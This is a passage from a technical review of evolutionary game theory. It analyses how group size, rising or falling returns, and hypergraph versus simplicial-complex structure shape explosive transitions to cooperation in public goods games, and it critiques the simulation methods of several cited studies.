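To average this over a well-mixed population, consider one partner at a time. A partner who cooperates multiplies the value of the player's contribution by d, and one who defects leaves it unchanged. The average factor is ρd + (1 − ρ), or 1 + (d − 1)ρ. Partners are independent, so the factors for the ℓ − 1 partners multiply. With d_ℓ for the returns factor in groups of size ℓ, the average advantage of a cooperator is

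π_C − π_D = (r/ℓ)(1 + (d_ℓ − 1)ρ)^(ℓ−1) − 1.

A mixed population is at rest where this is zero, so the condition is

(r/ℓ)(1 + (d_ℓ − 1)ρ)^(ℓ−1) = 1.

Solving for ρ gives

ρ = [(ℓ/r)^(1/(ℓ−1)) − 1]/(d_ℓ − 1).

Full defection (ρ = 0) is stable when r < ℓ, because the advantage of cooperating is then negative. Full cooperation (ρ = 1) is stable when r > ℓ/d_ℓ^(ℓ−1), because the advantage is then positive. With constant returns, the two thresholds are equal. With falling returns, the threshold for full cooperation is higher than ℓ, so neither extreme is stable between the thresholds and the population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors. With rising returns, the threshold for full cooperation is lower than ℓ, and both extremes are stable between the thresholds.

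The table works this out for groups of three with falling returns, and for groups of three and pairs with rising returns.

| r | ℓ = 3, d₃ = 0.5 | ℓ = 3, d₃ = 1.5 | ℓ = 2, d₂ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | full defection | full defection | full defection |
| 1.5 | full defection | bistable, critical mass 0.83 | bistable, critical mass 0.67 |
| 1.8 | full defection | bistable, critical mass 0.58 | bistable, critical mass 0.22 |
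| 2 | full defection | bistable, critical mass 0.45 | full cooperation |
| 2.5 | full defection | bistable, critical mass 0.19 | full cooperation |
| 4 | 27% cooperators | full cooperation | full cooperation |
| 6 | 59% cooperators | full cooperation | full cooperation |
| 9 | 85% cooperators | full cooperation | full cooperation |
| 12 | full cooperation | full cooperation | full cooperation |

When returns fall, cooperation rises continuously from zero at r = 3 to 100% at r = 12. When returns rise, full cooperation becomes stable at r = 1.33 in groups of three, and full defection stays stable up to r = 3. Llabrés and colleagues found that the equation closely matched simulations of 12,000 well-mixed players.

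Rising returns therefore produce both features of an explosive transition. The hysteresis loop also closes, as long as a few players of each strategy always remain. In groups of three with d₃ = 1.5, a population made up almost entirely of defectors stays that way as r rises, until it jumps to full cooperation at r = 3. If r then falls, cooperation does not collapse until r = 1.33.

### Pairs with rising returns jump too

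In pairs with d₂ = 1.5, full cooperation and full defection are both stable from r = 1.33 to r = 2. At r = 1.6 and a cost of 1, two cooperators share a benefit of 1.6 + 2.4 = 4, so each earns 2 − 1 = 1. A lone cooperator earns 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the defector it meets earns 0.8. This is a Stag Hunt with T = 0.8, S = −0.2 and a critical mass of 50%.

At lower r, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When r is 1.3, for example, two cooperators earn 0.625 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 0.65. Once r passes 1.33, defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt and full cooperation becomes stable. The same change in incentives causes the jump in groups of three, so the jump alone is not evidence that groups matter.

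Hauert and colleagues point out that larger groups in their model produce no kinds of outcome that pairs don't. The average advantage either rises or falls steadily with ρ, so it crosses zero at most once for any group size. Group size does affect the width of the bistable range. With a returns factor of 1.5, the range is 0.67 wide for pairs, 1.67 for groups of three and 4.0 for groups of five.

Group size also affects the critical mass, but the direction depends on whether r or r/ℓ is held fixed. At r = 1.6 and d = 1.5, pairs need 50% cooperators and groups of three need 74%. If r/ℓ is instead 0.8 for both sizes, pairs still need 50%, but groups of three need only 24%. A lone contributor then gets back the same share in both sizes, but the larger group has one more partner who can raise the value of a contribution.

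### Why these jumps lead to full cooperation

In the model of Civilini and colleagues, the cooperative state is a mixture of cooperators and defectors. A public goods game with a single group size and returns factor cannot have such a state when full defection is also stable. This is because the gain from cooperating changes differently with the number of cooperating partners in the two models.

In the main simulations of Civilini and colleagues, the gains from cooperating with zero, one and two cooperating partners are −0.1, 0.5 and −0.1. Because the gains rise and then fall, their average can cross zero twice as the cooperation level increases. In a public goods game with rising returns, the gain increases with each additional cooperating partner. For example, the gains are −0.33, 0 and 0.5 when r = 2 and d₃ = 1.5. If the average gain is positive at some cooperation level, it is also positive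 at every higher level, so cooperation continues to rise until it reaches 100%.

This also explains why full cooperation becomes stable exactly where the dilemma stops being strict. With rising returns, the gain is highest when all partners cooperate. Once that gain is positive, a population made up almost entirely of cooperators is stable, because all partners cooperate in nearly all its groups. In the games of Civilini and colleagues, the gain is highest with one cooperating and one defecting partner. A slightly positive gain is not enough there, because no cooperation level produces only such groups.

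Hauert and colleagues also extended their model to produce a jump to a mixture of cooperators and defectors. They assumed that defectors compete for the benefit, so each defector receives less when the group contains more of them. In one example with groups of three, the first contribution gives each member 1 and costs the contributor 1.1, and a second defector halves each defector's payoff.

With constant returns, the gains from cooperating in this example are −0.1, 0.4 and −0.1, almost the same as in the simulations of Civilini and colleagues. The well-mixed equation gives a critical mass of 11% and a stable state with 89% cooperators. As the returns factor rises from a low value, a stable mixture first appears at about 0.81, with 32% cooperators. Full defection remains stable throughout. Hauert and colleagues had described this kind of jump to a stable mixture in a three-player game 18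 years before the hypergraph model. The hump is also easier to interpret here. When one partner cooperates and the other defects, there is something to share, and a player who also defected would have to compete with the other defector for it.

### Mixing pairs and groups of three

Llabrés and colleagues then let pairs and groups of three have different returns factors, d₂ and d₃. With a fraction δ of three-player games, the average advantage of a cooperator is

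(1 − δ)[(r/2)(1 + (d₂ − 1)ρ) − 1] + δ[(r/3)(1 + (d₃ − 1)ρ)² − 1].

If returns fall in both group sizes, or rise in both, mixing the sizes only moves the thresholds. If returns fall in one size and rise in the other, a new outcome is possible, in which full cooperation and a mixture of cooperators and defectors are both stable.

In one example, δ = 0.25, and returns fall steeply in pairs (d₂ = 0.5) and rise steeply in groups of three (d₃ = 1.8). The table shows the average gains from cooperating at r = 2.2, in units of the cost.

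| Cooperation level | Gain in a pair game | Gain in a three-player game | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.27 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.44 | −0.022 |
| 1 | −0.45 | 1.38 | 0.007 |

When cooperators are rare, cooperating has a positive average advantage because a lone contributor in a pair gets back more than it contributed. As cooperation spreads, contributions become less valuable in pairs and more valuable in groups of three. The change per game is larger in groups of three, but three quarters of a player's games are in pairs, so the average advantage falls at first and turns negative. It becomes positive again when almost everybody cooperates, because the high returns in groups of three then outweigh the losses in pairs. At r = 2.2, the stable mixture has 8% cooperators, and a population needs more than 94% cooperators to reach full cooperation.

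If r rises slowly from a low value, cooperation begins continuously at r of about 2.18. It reaches 32% at r = 2.24 and 51% at about 2.25, where the mixture of cooperators and defectors disappears and the population jumps to full cooperation. If r then falls, full cooperation lasts down to 2.19, where the population drops to about 2% cooperators. Raising r therefore produces a continuous transition followed by an explosive one. Cooperation can begin without a critical mass, but it needs one to become complete when r is between 2.19 and 2.25. This range is narrow, and the average payoff differences within it are at most about 3% of the cost, so random fluctuations could easily hide the jump in a small population.

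Falling returns in one group size and rising returns in the other don't guarantee a jump. With δ = 0.25 and d₂ = 0.5, the stable mixture exists alongside full cooperation only if d₃ is between about 1.67 and 2.13.

| d₃ | What happens as r rises from a low value |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | cooperation grows continuously from 0 at r = 2.18 to 100% at r = 2.67 |
| 1.8 | cooperation grows from 0 at r = 2.18, then jumps from 51% to 100% at r = 2.25 |
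| 1.9 | cooperation grows from 0 at r = 2.18, then jumps from 28% to 100% at r = 2.21 |
| 2.2 | cooperation jumps from 0 to 100% at r = 2.18 |

The onset is at r = 2.18 in every row because a lone cooperator has no cooperating partners, so the returns factors don't affect its payoff. But full cooperation becomes stable at lower r as d₃ rises. For d₃ = 1.9, it is stable from r = 2.05, at first alongside full defection and then, as r increases, alongside the mixture.

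### What the number of players contributes

Llabrés and colleagues prove that a mix of two group sizes has at most two mixed resting points. The same limit holds for any number of sizes because of how the average advantage varies with ρ. In pairs, it is a straight line. In larger groups, it bends upwards if returns rise or fall and is straight if they are constant. A weighted average of such curves cannot bend downwards anywhere, so it crosses zero at most twice, and mixed resting points occur only where it is zero.

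A curve like this can cross zero twice only by starting above zero, dipping below it and rising back above it. In a well-mixed population, the stable mixture can therefore coexist with full cooperation but not with full defection. The jump found by Civilini and colleagues requires a curve that starts below zero, rises above it and falls back below it, which no mix of group sizes with these returns can produce.

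The new outcome requires at least some games with three or more players. If a population plays only in pairs, the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors changes linearly with the fraction of cooperators, even if returns fall in some pairs and rise in others, so it can cross zero only once. The groups do not need to differ in size. Llabrés and colleagues note that another recent model produced similar bistability in groups of a single size, where returns fell in some games and rose in others.

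Adding three-player games can raise cooperation at first and later make it depend on how many cooperators there are at the start. With r = 2.5, d₂ = 0.5 and d₃ = 1.8, 40% of a well-mixed population cooperates when all games are in pairs. As the fraction δ of three-player games increases, cooperation rises continuously and reaches 100% at δ of about 0.18. Above δ = 0.6, full defection also becomes stable, because a lone cooperator gets back less from a group of three than from a pair. A population that starts with too few cooperators then never reaches full cooperation. At δ = 0.8, it needs to start with about 9%.

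### Hypergraphs with hubs

Llabrés and colleagues also simulated 2,400 players on two types of hypergraph. In the random regular type, every player had exactly six pair games and two three-player games. The scale-free type had the same averages, but a few hubs had far more games than everybody else. The returns factors were 0.5 in pairs and 1.5 in groups of three, for which the well-mixed equation predicts that cooperation rises continuously between r = 2.18 and r = 2.67. Players compared total payoffs and imitated each other by the Fermi rule.

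Random regular hypergraphs closely followed this prediction. Llabrés and colleagues attribute the agreement to the imitation rule and caution that regular structures may not always behave like well-mixed populations. In *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*, Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues (2020) had concluded from public goods games on several hypergraphs that group interactions promote cooperation, much as network structure can. The effect evidently depends on the model's details.

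On scale-free hypergraphs, cooperation began at lower r, and some transitions became discontinuous. Llabrés and colleagues found ranges with two or more stable states. In some cases, two different mixtures of cooperators and defectors were stable alongside full defection or full cooperation. With the same payoffs, the well-mixed equation allows none of these effects. It assumes that every player faces the same proportion of cooperators, whereas players around a hub tend to adopt the hub's strategy.

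The evidence for these jumps is less direct than in a well-mixed population. For each setting, the researchers generated ten hypergraphs and ran 100 simulations on each hypergraph from each of ten starting levels of cooperation. They then pooled the runs in which both strategies survived and looked for peaks in the distribution of cooperation levels. Scale-free hypergraphs can differ a lot from one another because a few large hubs have a strong influence, so two peaks might come from two hypergraphs with one stable mixture each rather than from one hypergraph with two stable mixtures. Plotting a separate distribution for each hypergraph would distinguish these cases.

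The results also do not show whether the advantage of hubs depends on group interactions. Hubs help cooperation on ordinary scale-free networks too, when players add up their payoffs. A comparison with pairwise games on a scale-free network, with the same returns, would show how much the groups add.

### Who cooperates first

On a scale-free hypergraph, the position of the initial cooperators matters as well as their number, whereas in a well-mixed population only the number matters. Llabrés and colleagues started runs with 5% cooperators (120 players), placed either on the hubs, the players with the most games, or on the players with the fewest. The transition to full cooperation came at a much lower r when the cooperators started on the hubs, and at a higher r than in a well-mixed population when they started on the least connected players.

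These hypergraphs therefore have no single critical mass. At the same payoffs, an initial 5% of cooperators can succeed or fail depending on which players they are. Experiments or simulations that place the first cooperators at random measure an intermediate critical mass, and on a small hypergraph the result may depend on whether a hub is among them.

Players can be hubs in pair games, in three-player games or in both. Llabrés and colleagues varied the correlation between players' numbers of pair games and three-player games from −1, where the players with the most pair games had the fewest three-player games, to 1, where the same players had the most of both. They recorded the lowest r at which some stable state had more than 80% cooperators.

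This value hardly changed while the correlation was negative, but it fell as the correlation became more positive. The fall was steepest in the most unequal hypergraphs. One likely reason is that a positive correlation concentrates both kinds of game on the same players. A cooperating hub can then earn a large total from its games, and more players can copy it.

The value was also below that of random regular hypergraphs at every correlation. However, the runs on scale-free hypergraphs started with cooperators on the hubs. This placement alone lowers the transition, so the comparison overstates how much the structure would help cooperators placed at random.

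### The chance that one cooperator takes over

Other research examines fixation, where one strategy takes over the whole population. Llabrés and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Anzhi Sheng, Qi Su, Long Wang and Joshua Plotkin analysed public goods games with rising and falling returns on arbitrary hypergraphs. They found that, under weak selection and death-birth updating, higher-order networks promoted cooperation more than well-mixed populations and pairwise networks did.

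*Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* applies the usual test of whether selection favours cooperation to five rules under which players imitate in groups. Selection favours cooperation if the strategy of a single cooperator among defectors has more than a 1/N chance of eventually taking over, where N is the number of players. Without selection, the chance is exactly 1/N because each player's strategy is equally likely to take over.

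In 2026, Sheng, Alex McAvoy and colleagues derived explicit thresholds for large hypergraphs in which each player belongs to k groups of equal size, again using death-birth updating (*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*). Under these conditions, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating partner across its other groups than a defector has.

With constant returns, the threshold follows directly. In units of the cost, the extra partner is worth r/ℓ to the cooperator. The cooperator's own contributions lose it 1 − r/ℓ in each of k groups. Cooperation is favoured if r/ℓ is greater than k(1 − r/ℓ), which gives

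r > ℓk/(k + 1).

For groups of three, the threshold is 2 if each player belongs to two groups, and it approaches the well-mixed value of 3 as the number of groups per player grows. Unlike in the simulations with the Fermi rule on random regular hypergraphs, structure affects the threshold here even though all players play the same number of games.

Formulas for rising and falling returns are longer. For groups of three, they give the following values.

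| Returns factor | Favoured above, two groups per player | Favoured above, very many groups per player | Full defection stable below | Full cooperation stable above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.22 | 4.24 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 3 | 1.33 |

The last two columns are for a well-mixed population. With a returns factor of 1.5 and two groups per player, selection favours a single cooperator from r = 1.32. This is slightly below 1.33, so defecting still always gives a higher payoff in a single game, but cooperators benefit from meeting each other more often.

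The test for fixation gives one threshold even where two outcomes are stable, so it cannot detect a jump. With a returns factor of 1.5 and very many groups per player, selection favours cooperation above r = 2.18, which is in the middle of the bistable range. The critical mass of cooperators there is about 35%, so a single cooperator in a large population will almost certainly die out. "Favours" here means only that its chance of taking over is slightly above 1/N, where N is the population size.

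## The same groups on hypergraphs and simplicial complexes

Cooperation jumps in the random hypergraphs of Civilini and colleagues, where two players who meet in a pair seldom also meet in a group of three. The bistability disappeared on lattices, where neighbours tend to share neighbours. The jump may therefore depend on how the groups are placed in the network. Simplicial complexes offer a test of this, because in them every two members of a group are also connected as a pair.

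### Triangles played as pairs or as groups

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary games on simplicial complexes*, grew a network of 2,000 players out of triangles. They began with five players who were all connected to each other. Each new player then connected to both ends of a randomly chosen link, which added one triangle. Players had four neighbours on average, though a few hubs had many more.

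In a chosen share of the triangles, the three players interact as a group, and in the rest they play three separate pair games. When the share of group triangles is zero, the model is an ordinary two-player game, which provides a baseline with the same connections.

Players can cooperate with some neighbours and defect against others. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo form a triangle. If they play in pairs, Ada and Ben play Game 1. If they play as a group, Ada and Ben play Game 2 when Cleo cooperates with both or defects against both, and Game 3 when she cooperates with only one. Guo and colleagues gave Games 1 and 3 the same payoffs, so a group differs from three pairs only when the third player treats the other two alike.

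In one set of simulations, Games 1 and 3 were a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.2 and S = −0.2. Defection dominated when all triangles consisted of pairwise interactions. As groups became more common, the population shifted to cooperation if Game 2 was a Harmony game, or a Stag Hunt with a low enough T.

Between the two extremes, cooperators and defectors could coexist, with the majority switching back and forth and each strategy averaging about half. The two examples that Guo and colleagues followed over time had a Stag Hunt or a Snowdrift game as Games 1 and 3, and groups made up 40% and 77.5% of the triangles. They conclude that this kind of coexistence "can't be explained by any pairwise schemes", whatever the network. This is too strong as a general claim, because cooperators and defectors also coexist in two-player Prisoner's Dilemmas on square lattices, and in the Snowdrift game even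 in a well-mixed population.

The baseline also controls for the network but not for the payoffs. If each player used the same strategy against everybody, Cleo would treat Ada and Ben alike, so Game 3 would never occur. A group would then be equivalent to three pair games with the payoffs of Game 2, and making groups more common would only replace one two-player game with another.

Suppose Game 2 is a Stag Hunt with T = 0.2 and S = −0.5. In a well-mixed population, the average game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt once 20% of the triangles are groups. When that share reaches 57%, the critical mass of cooperators falls below 50%, so a population that starts with half cooperators would end up cooperating instead of defecting, even without group interaction. One could test what the groups add by letting the same share of triangles play Game 2 whatever the third player does.

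The simulations don't show whether the shift is a jump either. Guo and colleagues used one network and one starting condition for each setting, and averaged cooperation over the last 5,000 of 30,000 steps. They report similar results for other network sizes and noise levels, but detecting bistability requires runs that start from different levels of cooperation.

### One backbone, two placements

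Rao and Huang used the same growth rule, starting from three players, and then placed the three-player groups in two ways. In the simplicial complex, every triangle of the network is also a group. The hypergraph has the same pair connections and the same number of groups, but the group members are randomly rewired. In both cases, players in a large network take part in an average of four pair games and three group games.

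In this model, players play group games in addition to pair games, whereas in the model of Guo and colleagues the group games replace the pair games. Each player has one strategy and compares its average payoff per game with that of a random partner under the Fermi rule, so hubs gain no payoff advantage from playing more games.

In a pair game, each cooperator pays 1, and both players receive r/2 for every cooperator in the pair. In a group, each member receives

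3αr(S/3)^γ,

and cooperators again pay 1. S here is the number of cooperators in the group, not the sucker's payoff. The weight α scales the benefit, and the exponent γ determines how it grows with the number of cooperators. If all three cooperate, each receives 3αr whatever γ is. The table shows how much a player's own contribution adds to its benefit when α = 0.2, before the cost of 1.

| Cooperating partners | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
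|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35r | 0.20r | 0.07r |
| One | 0.14r | 0.20r | 0.20r |
| Two | 0.11r | 0.20r | 0.33r |

Returns fall when γ is below 1 and rise when it is above 1. As in well-mixed public goods games, rising returns can make both full defection and full cooperation stable.

In this model, pair games support cooperation and group games hold it back, though less so when many players cooperate. Near the transition for γ = 2, r is about 2.75. A contribution in a pair then returns 1.38 to the contributor, so cooperating always gives the higher payoff. In a group it returns at most 0.92, so defecting always does better. In the model of Civilini and colleagues, by contrast, groups reward cooperation and pairs punish it.

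### Where the transitions lie

Rao and Huang also tested a stricter payoff, in which a group yields its benefit of 3αr only if all three members cooperate. With α = 0.2, they identified the value of r closest to the transition for each payoff. The last column below is calculated for a well-mixed population in which everybody plays four pair games and three group games.

| Group payoff | Random groups | Closed triangles | Well-mixed value for 50% |
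|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 2.78 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| γ = 2 | 2.75 | 2.82 | 2.69 |
| All must cooperate | 2.86 | 2.94 | 2.86 |

For γ = 0.5, the last column gives the r at which half the population cooperates in the stable state. For the other two payoffs, it gives the r at which the critical mass is 50%. With γ = 2, for example, a cooperator's total advantage over seven games is

r(2.2 + 0.8ρ) − 7.

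This is zero at ρ = 0.5 when r = 2.69. Full cooperation is stable from r = 2.33, and full defection is stable up to r = 3.18.

The simulated values for random groups lie close to the last column. If about half the players cooperate at the start of a random run, the transition values for the two explosive cases are the values of r at which the critical mass falls to that starting level. Runs that started with fewer cooperators would switch at a higher r. Closed triangles raise all three values by 0.07 or 0.08, so they make cooperation slightly harder to reach from random starts.

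### Two outcomes or a broad spread

With γ = 0.5, average cooperation rose gradually on both structures. Rao and Huang then examined the final cooperation levels of 3,000 runs near each transition. Most runs ended at intermediate levels, and the distribution had a single peak, which was broader on closed triangles. The well-mixed equation also predicts an intermediate level, 56% cooperators at r = 2.78. Hysteresis scans showed no visible difference between rising and falling r.

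With γ = 2 and random groups, most of the 3,000 runs ended near full defection or near full cooperation. The scans showed a wide hysteresis loop, which did not shrink when the population grew from 500 to 800 players. Together, these results are good evidence of an explosive transition.

On closed triangles, the final levels were spread broadly instead of forming two peaks. The hysteresis loop was much narrower but remained open, even with 800 players. Rao and Huang therefore argue that closing the triangles breaks the two outcomes into many long-lived intermediate states, rather than turning the jump into an ordinary continuous transition. The all-must-cooperate payoff also produced two outcomes for random groups and a broad spread for closed triangles, so the effect does not depend on the formula with γ.

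### Do the same players cooperate each time?

Two runs can end with the same number of cooperators in different places, so Rao and Huang measured the agreement between two final configurations, which is the share of players who use the same strategy in both. They call this overlap, but it is unrelated to the overlap between pairs and groups. They sampled 10,000 pairs from the 3,000 runs.

With γ = 2, most pairs of runs on random groups agreed on either very many players or very few, while agreement on closed triangles varied widely around intermediate values. With γ = 0.5, agreement clustered around one half on both structures, though less tightly on closed triangles.

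Much of this follows from the cooperation levels alone. If cooperators' positions are random, two runs that both end with 95% cooperators agree on about 90% of players, two runs with 60% agree on about 52%, and a run with 95% agrees with a run with 5% on about 10%. A broad spread of cooperation levels therefore produces a broad spread of agreement even when positions are random. Showing that particular regions of the network tend to hold cooperators would require subtracting the agreement expected from the levels.

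### Clusters that survive without spreading

Rao and Huang tracked the largest connected cluster of cooperators over time to see how the final states arise. With random groups and γ = 2, this cluster usually either shrank to almost nothing or grew to include nearly the whole population. On closed triangles, clusters of intermediate size often persisted.

Their explanation is that closed triangles keep the benefits of group cooperation local. A few cooperators whose groups share members can support each other, so they survive more easily. But the same groups give little support to cooperators elsewhere, so the cluster has trouble spreading. Random groups connect distant players, so small clusters get little support, but once enough players cooperate, the benefits reach the whole network.

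Rao and Huang tested both parts of this explanation with a seeding experiment. They placed the initial cooperators at random, on the players in the most group games, or on those in the fewest. They ran 1,000 simulations for each placement and recorded two outcomes.

| | Local survival | Spread to the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cooperators | 10%, 15% or 20% | 30%, 40% or 50% |
| Counts as success | more than 15% at the end | more than 85% at the end |
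| Random groups | rare for every placement | increasingly likely with more initial cooperators |
| Closed triangles | much more common, especially from players with many groups | rare even from players with many groups |

Other cut-offs, from 5% to 20% for survival and from 80% to 95% for spreading, gave the same pattern. The experiment supports the explanation, but the evidence on survival is weaker because slow decline can be counted as survival. For example, a run that starts with 20% cooperators and has fallen to 16% when it stops counts as a success.

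The placement also selects different kinds of players on the two structures. In the simplicial complex, a player with k neighbours belongs to k − 1 groups, so the players in the most groups are also the hubs. In a large network of this kind, the best-connected tenth of players have about 36% of all connection ends. Imitators choose a random partner, so they consult hubs more often than other players, and cooperators placed on hubs start with extra influence. With random groups, a player's number of groups is a poor predictor of its number of pair connections.

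### Rewiring some of the groups

To move gradually from one structure to the other, Rao and Huang rewired each group of the simplicial complex with a certain probability, keeping γ at 2.

| Share of groups rewired | Result |
|---|---|
| 5% | broad spread, close to the simplicial complex |
| 10% | agreement between runs begins to collect at low and high values |
| 20% | clearer separation into two outcomes |

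A minority of random groups is thus enough to restore much of the two-outcome pattern. This evidence is useful because closure changes several other things at once.

Players meet fewer different people on closed triangles, because their group partners are also their pair partners. A player there has about four partners in all, compared with about ten when groups are random. Closure also spreads group games less evenly among players. In a large simplicial complex of this kind, about half the players belong to just one group, while hubs belong to many. When rewiring draws group members at random, only about 15% of players in the resulting hypergraph belong to exactly one group.

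In *Higher-order interactions shape collective dynamics differently in hypergraphs and simplicial complexes*, Zhang, Lucas and Battiston (2022) studied synchronization, in which connected units settle into a common rhythm. They found that group interactions typically helped synchronization in hypergraphs but hindered it in simplicial complexes. They linked the difference to inequality in how many interactions each unit has, and to whether the same units have many interactions of every size. Rao and Huang's two structures differ in both respects.

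After 20% of the groups have been rewired, however, players still have only about five partners on average, and the hubs still belong to far more groups than other players do. Much of the two-outcome pattern returns anyway, so neither the small number of partners nor the unequal group membership is likely to be the main reason it disappeared. The few random groups probably matter because they connect distant parts of the network.

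### Bottlenecks in the backbone

Such connections are especially important on this backbone. Suppose Dan joins the network by connecting to Ada and Ben, Eva then connects to Ada and Dan, and others attach to Eva's links. Everybody in the region that grows from the link between Ada and Dan can reach the rest of the network only through those two. The same is true of every link, so the network consists of regions that are each connected to the rest by just two players.

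A cluster of cooperators or defectors can fill one region and stop at such a bottleneck, but a random group can bypass it. Closed triangles might confine cooperation much less on a backbone with more routes between regions. Rao and Huang used only this growth rule, so their results can't separate the effect of closure from that of the bottlenecks.

Research on contagion also suggests that routes between distant parts of a network matter. Keating and Hébert-Dufresne (2025), in *Loops, not groups*, modelled a contagion on networks of pairs and triangles, in which two infected members of a triangle could have a boosted chance of infecting the third. They applied the boost either when one of the two had infected the other, or when the contagion had reached them by separate routes from outside the triangle. The boost for separate routes produced a discontinuous transition. The boost for infection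 within the triangle made outbreaks larger and more likely, but the transition stayed continuous.

On closed triangles, group members can easily influence each other directly. Random groups more often bring together players who became cooperators independently. The analogy with games is imperfect because defection also spreads by imitation, whereas an infected person in the contagion model simply stops being infectious.

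### Contagion on nested groups

Two further contagion studies separate the effect of closure from that of unequal participation. In *Nesting Controls Phase Transitions in Higher-Order Contagion*, Maia, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues (2026) started with a simplicial complex of 10,000 nodes and groups of up to six. They then swapped members between groups of equal size, which preserved the group sizes and the number of groups each node belonged to. The transition was continuous in the simplicial complex, and hysteresis grew as the swaps broke up the nesting of small groups inside larger ones.

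Malizia, Guzmán and colleagues (2026), in *Nested hyperedges promote the onset of collective transitions but suppress explosive behavior*, went further and gave every node the same number of interactions, five pairs and two groups of three. In simulations with 3,000 nodes, nesting the pairs inside the groups let the contagion start more easily but narrowed the bistable range. At one strength of group infection, complete nesting removed bistability. At a higher strength, their equations predict that some bistability remains even with complete nesting, much as a narrow hysteresis loop does in Rao and Huang's game.

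In both studies, contagion started more easily on nested groups, whereas closed triangles raised Rao and Huang's transition values. These measures are not equivalent, because the contagion thresholds apply to infections that start with very few cases, while the game's transition values probably come from runs that started with many cooperators. The better survival of small cooperative clusters is a closer parallel to contagion starting more easily.

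The same control is possible in games. One could repeat Rao and Huang's comparison using the partner swaps by which Sadekar and colleagues varied overlap. This would show how much of the effect remains when each player's number of games is fixed.

### Small populations and short runs

Rao and Huang report using 500 and 800 players for their hysteresis scans. Their main runs lasted 150,000 single updates, or 300 per player with 500 players. Selection is also weak. In a well-mixed population at r = 2.75 and γ = 2, a defector who considers copying a cooperator does so with a probability between 47% and 54%, depending on how many others cooperate.

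Under these conditions, chance alone can produce a broad spread of final cooperation levels. If payoffs made no difference and 500 well-mixed players started with half cooperating, the levels after 300 updates per player would have a standard deviation of about 0.34, compared with 0.29 for levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. With random groups, selection was strong enough to produce two clear outcomes in the same time. On closed triangles, some of the intermediate states may be long-lived and others may be unfinished runs, and much longer runs would distinguish them.

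Larger networks would provide a different test. If the final level is an average over many independent local clusters, its spread across runs should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the population size. A network four times as large would have half the spread, and in a very large one nearly all runs with the same starting share of cooperators would end at the same level. If a few hubs determine the outcome, the spread should shrink more slowly. Going from 500 to 800 players would reduce the spread by only about a fifth if the clusters are independent.

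Rao and Huang also didn't measure critical exponents, so it's unclear whether the gradual transitions at γ = 0.5 belong to the directed percolation class, or what kind of transition closed triangles would produce at γ = 2 in an infinite network.

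## A two-player model with memory that reproduces the jump

In the random hypergraphs of Civilini and colleagues, cooperation jumps because three-player games add a hump to the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors. In October 2026, Villegas and Meloni showed that the same hump can arise when players meet only in pairs, as long as their meetings leave short-lived traces. They also worked out which features of the transition depend on the number of players in a game.

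### Coarse-graining

The approach starts with coarse-graining, a standard method in statistical physics. It divides a large population into cells of, say, a few hundred players and records only the fraction of cooperators in each cell, discarding who played whom and who copied whom. The resulting equation combines the average change within a cell, the exchange between neighbouring cells, and random fluctuations.

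The average change in the cooperation level is the same as in a well-mixed population, ρ(1 − ρ) tanh[w(π_C − π_D)/2]. The fluctuations don't depend on the payoffs, because under the Fermi rule the chance that a defector copies a given cooperator and the chance that the cooperator copies the defector add up to 1. Payoffs therefore affect which way players switch, but not how many switch. In a cell of 400 players with half cooperators, chance moves the cooperation level by about 2.5 percentage points per unit of time, whether the games have two players or three. Group games can thus affect the cooperation level only through the average change.

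Physicists use coarse-graining because processes that differ in almost every detail can follow the same equation at large scales. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Is higher-order physics different?*, give the example of a fluid flowing in a narrow gap between moving walls. Turbulence begins to sustain itself at a certain speed, and the exponents measured at that speed are those of directed percolation in one dimension.

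### Three coefficients

When cooperators are rare, ρ² is much smaller than ρ, and ρ³ is smaller still, so the first few powers of ρ describe the average change well. Leaving out the exchange between cells, the equation becomes

dρ/dt = g₁ρ + g₂ρ² − g₃ρ³ + noise,

where the typical size of the noise is proportional to √ρ. For the selection strength in the main simulations of Civilini and colleagues, the coefficients are

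g₁ = S/2, g₂ = (cδ − b − 3S)/2, g₃ = (2cδ − b − 2S)/2,

with b = T − S − 1 and c = a + b, as before. The first coefficient is the growth rate of a few isolated cooperators. The second describes how growth changes once cooperators begin to meet each other, and the third limits growth at higher levels.

An ordinary two-player game, with δ = 0, already has all three terms. Adding three-player games changes g₂ and g₃ but not g₁, because a lone cooperator earns S in either kind of game. Three-player games also add a term in ρ⁴, and larger groups would add higher powers, but none of these terms affect the critical behaviour near full defection. This is what Villegas and Meloni mean when they write that three-player games only set the values of the coefficients.

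Meloni, Gabrielli and Villegas had already used this approach for contagion in *Higher-order contagion processes in 3.99 dimensions* (2025), where a disease can spread along single links and also from two infected members of a triangle to the third. A triangle has no extra effect until two of its members are infected, so it changes the ρ² and ρ³ terms but not the ρ term. In a game, by contrast, g₁ would also depend on δ if a lone cooperator earned a different payoff in groups than in pairs.

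### Where the jump begins

The sign of g₂ at S = 0 determines the type of transition. If g₂ is negative, cooperators slow each other's spread, and cooperation rises gradually as S becomes positive. If g₂ is positive, cooperators help each other spread, so cooperation can persist in a population with many cooperators even when isolated cooperators die out.

The value of δ at which g₂ changes sign follows from a short calculation for T = 1.1 and a = 1. Suppose S is zero and cooperators are rare. A player then has a cooperating partner in a fraction ρ of pair games, and cooperating costs 0.1 in those games. In a group there are two partners, so exactly one of them cooperates in about 2ρ of the games, and cooperating gains 0.5. The average effect is −0.1ρ per pair game and +ρ per group game. These cancel when a player has ten pair games for every group game, which gives the tricritical point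 at δ = 1/11. The general formula is

δ = (T − 1)/(a + T − 1).

A higher temptation moves this point up, to 0.29 for T = 1.4, while a more favourable group game moves it down, to 0.05 for a = 2.

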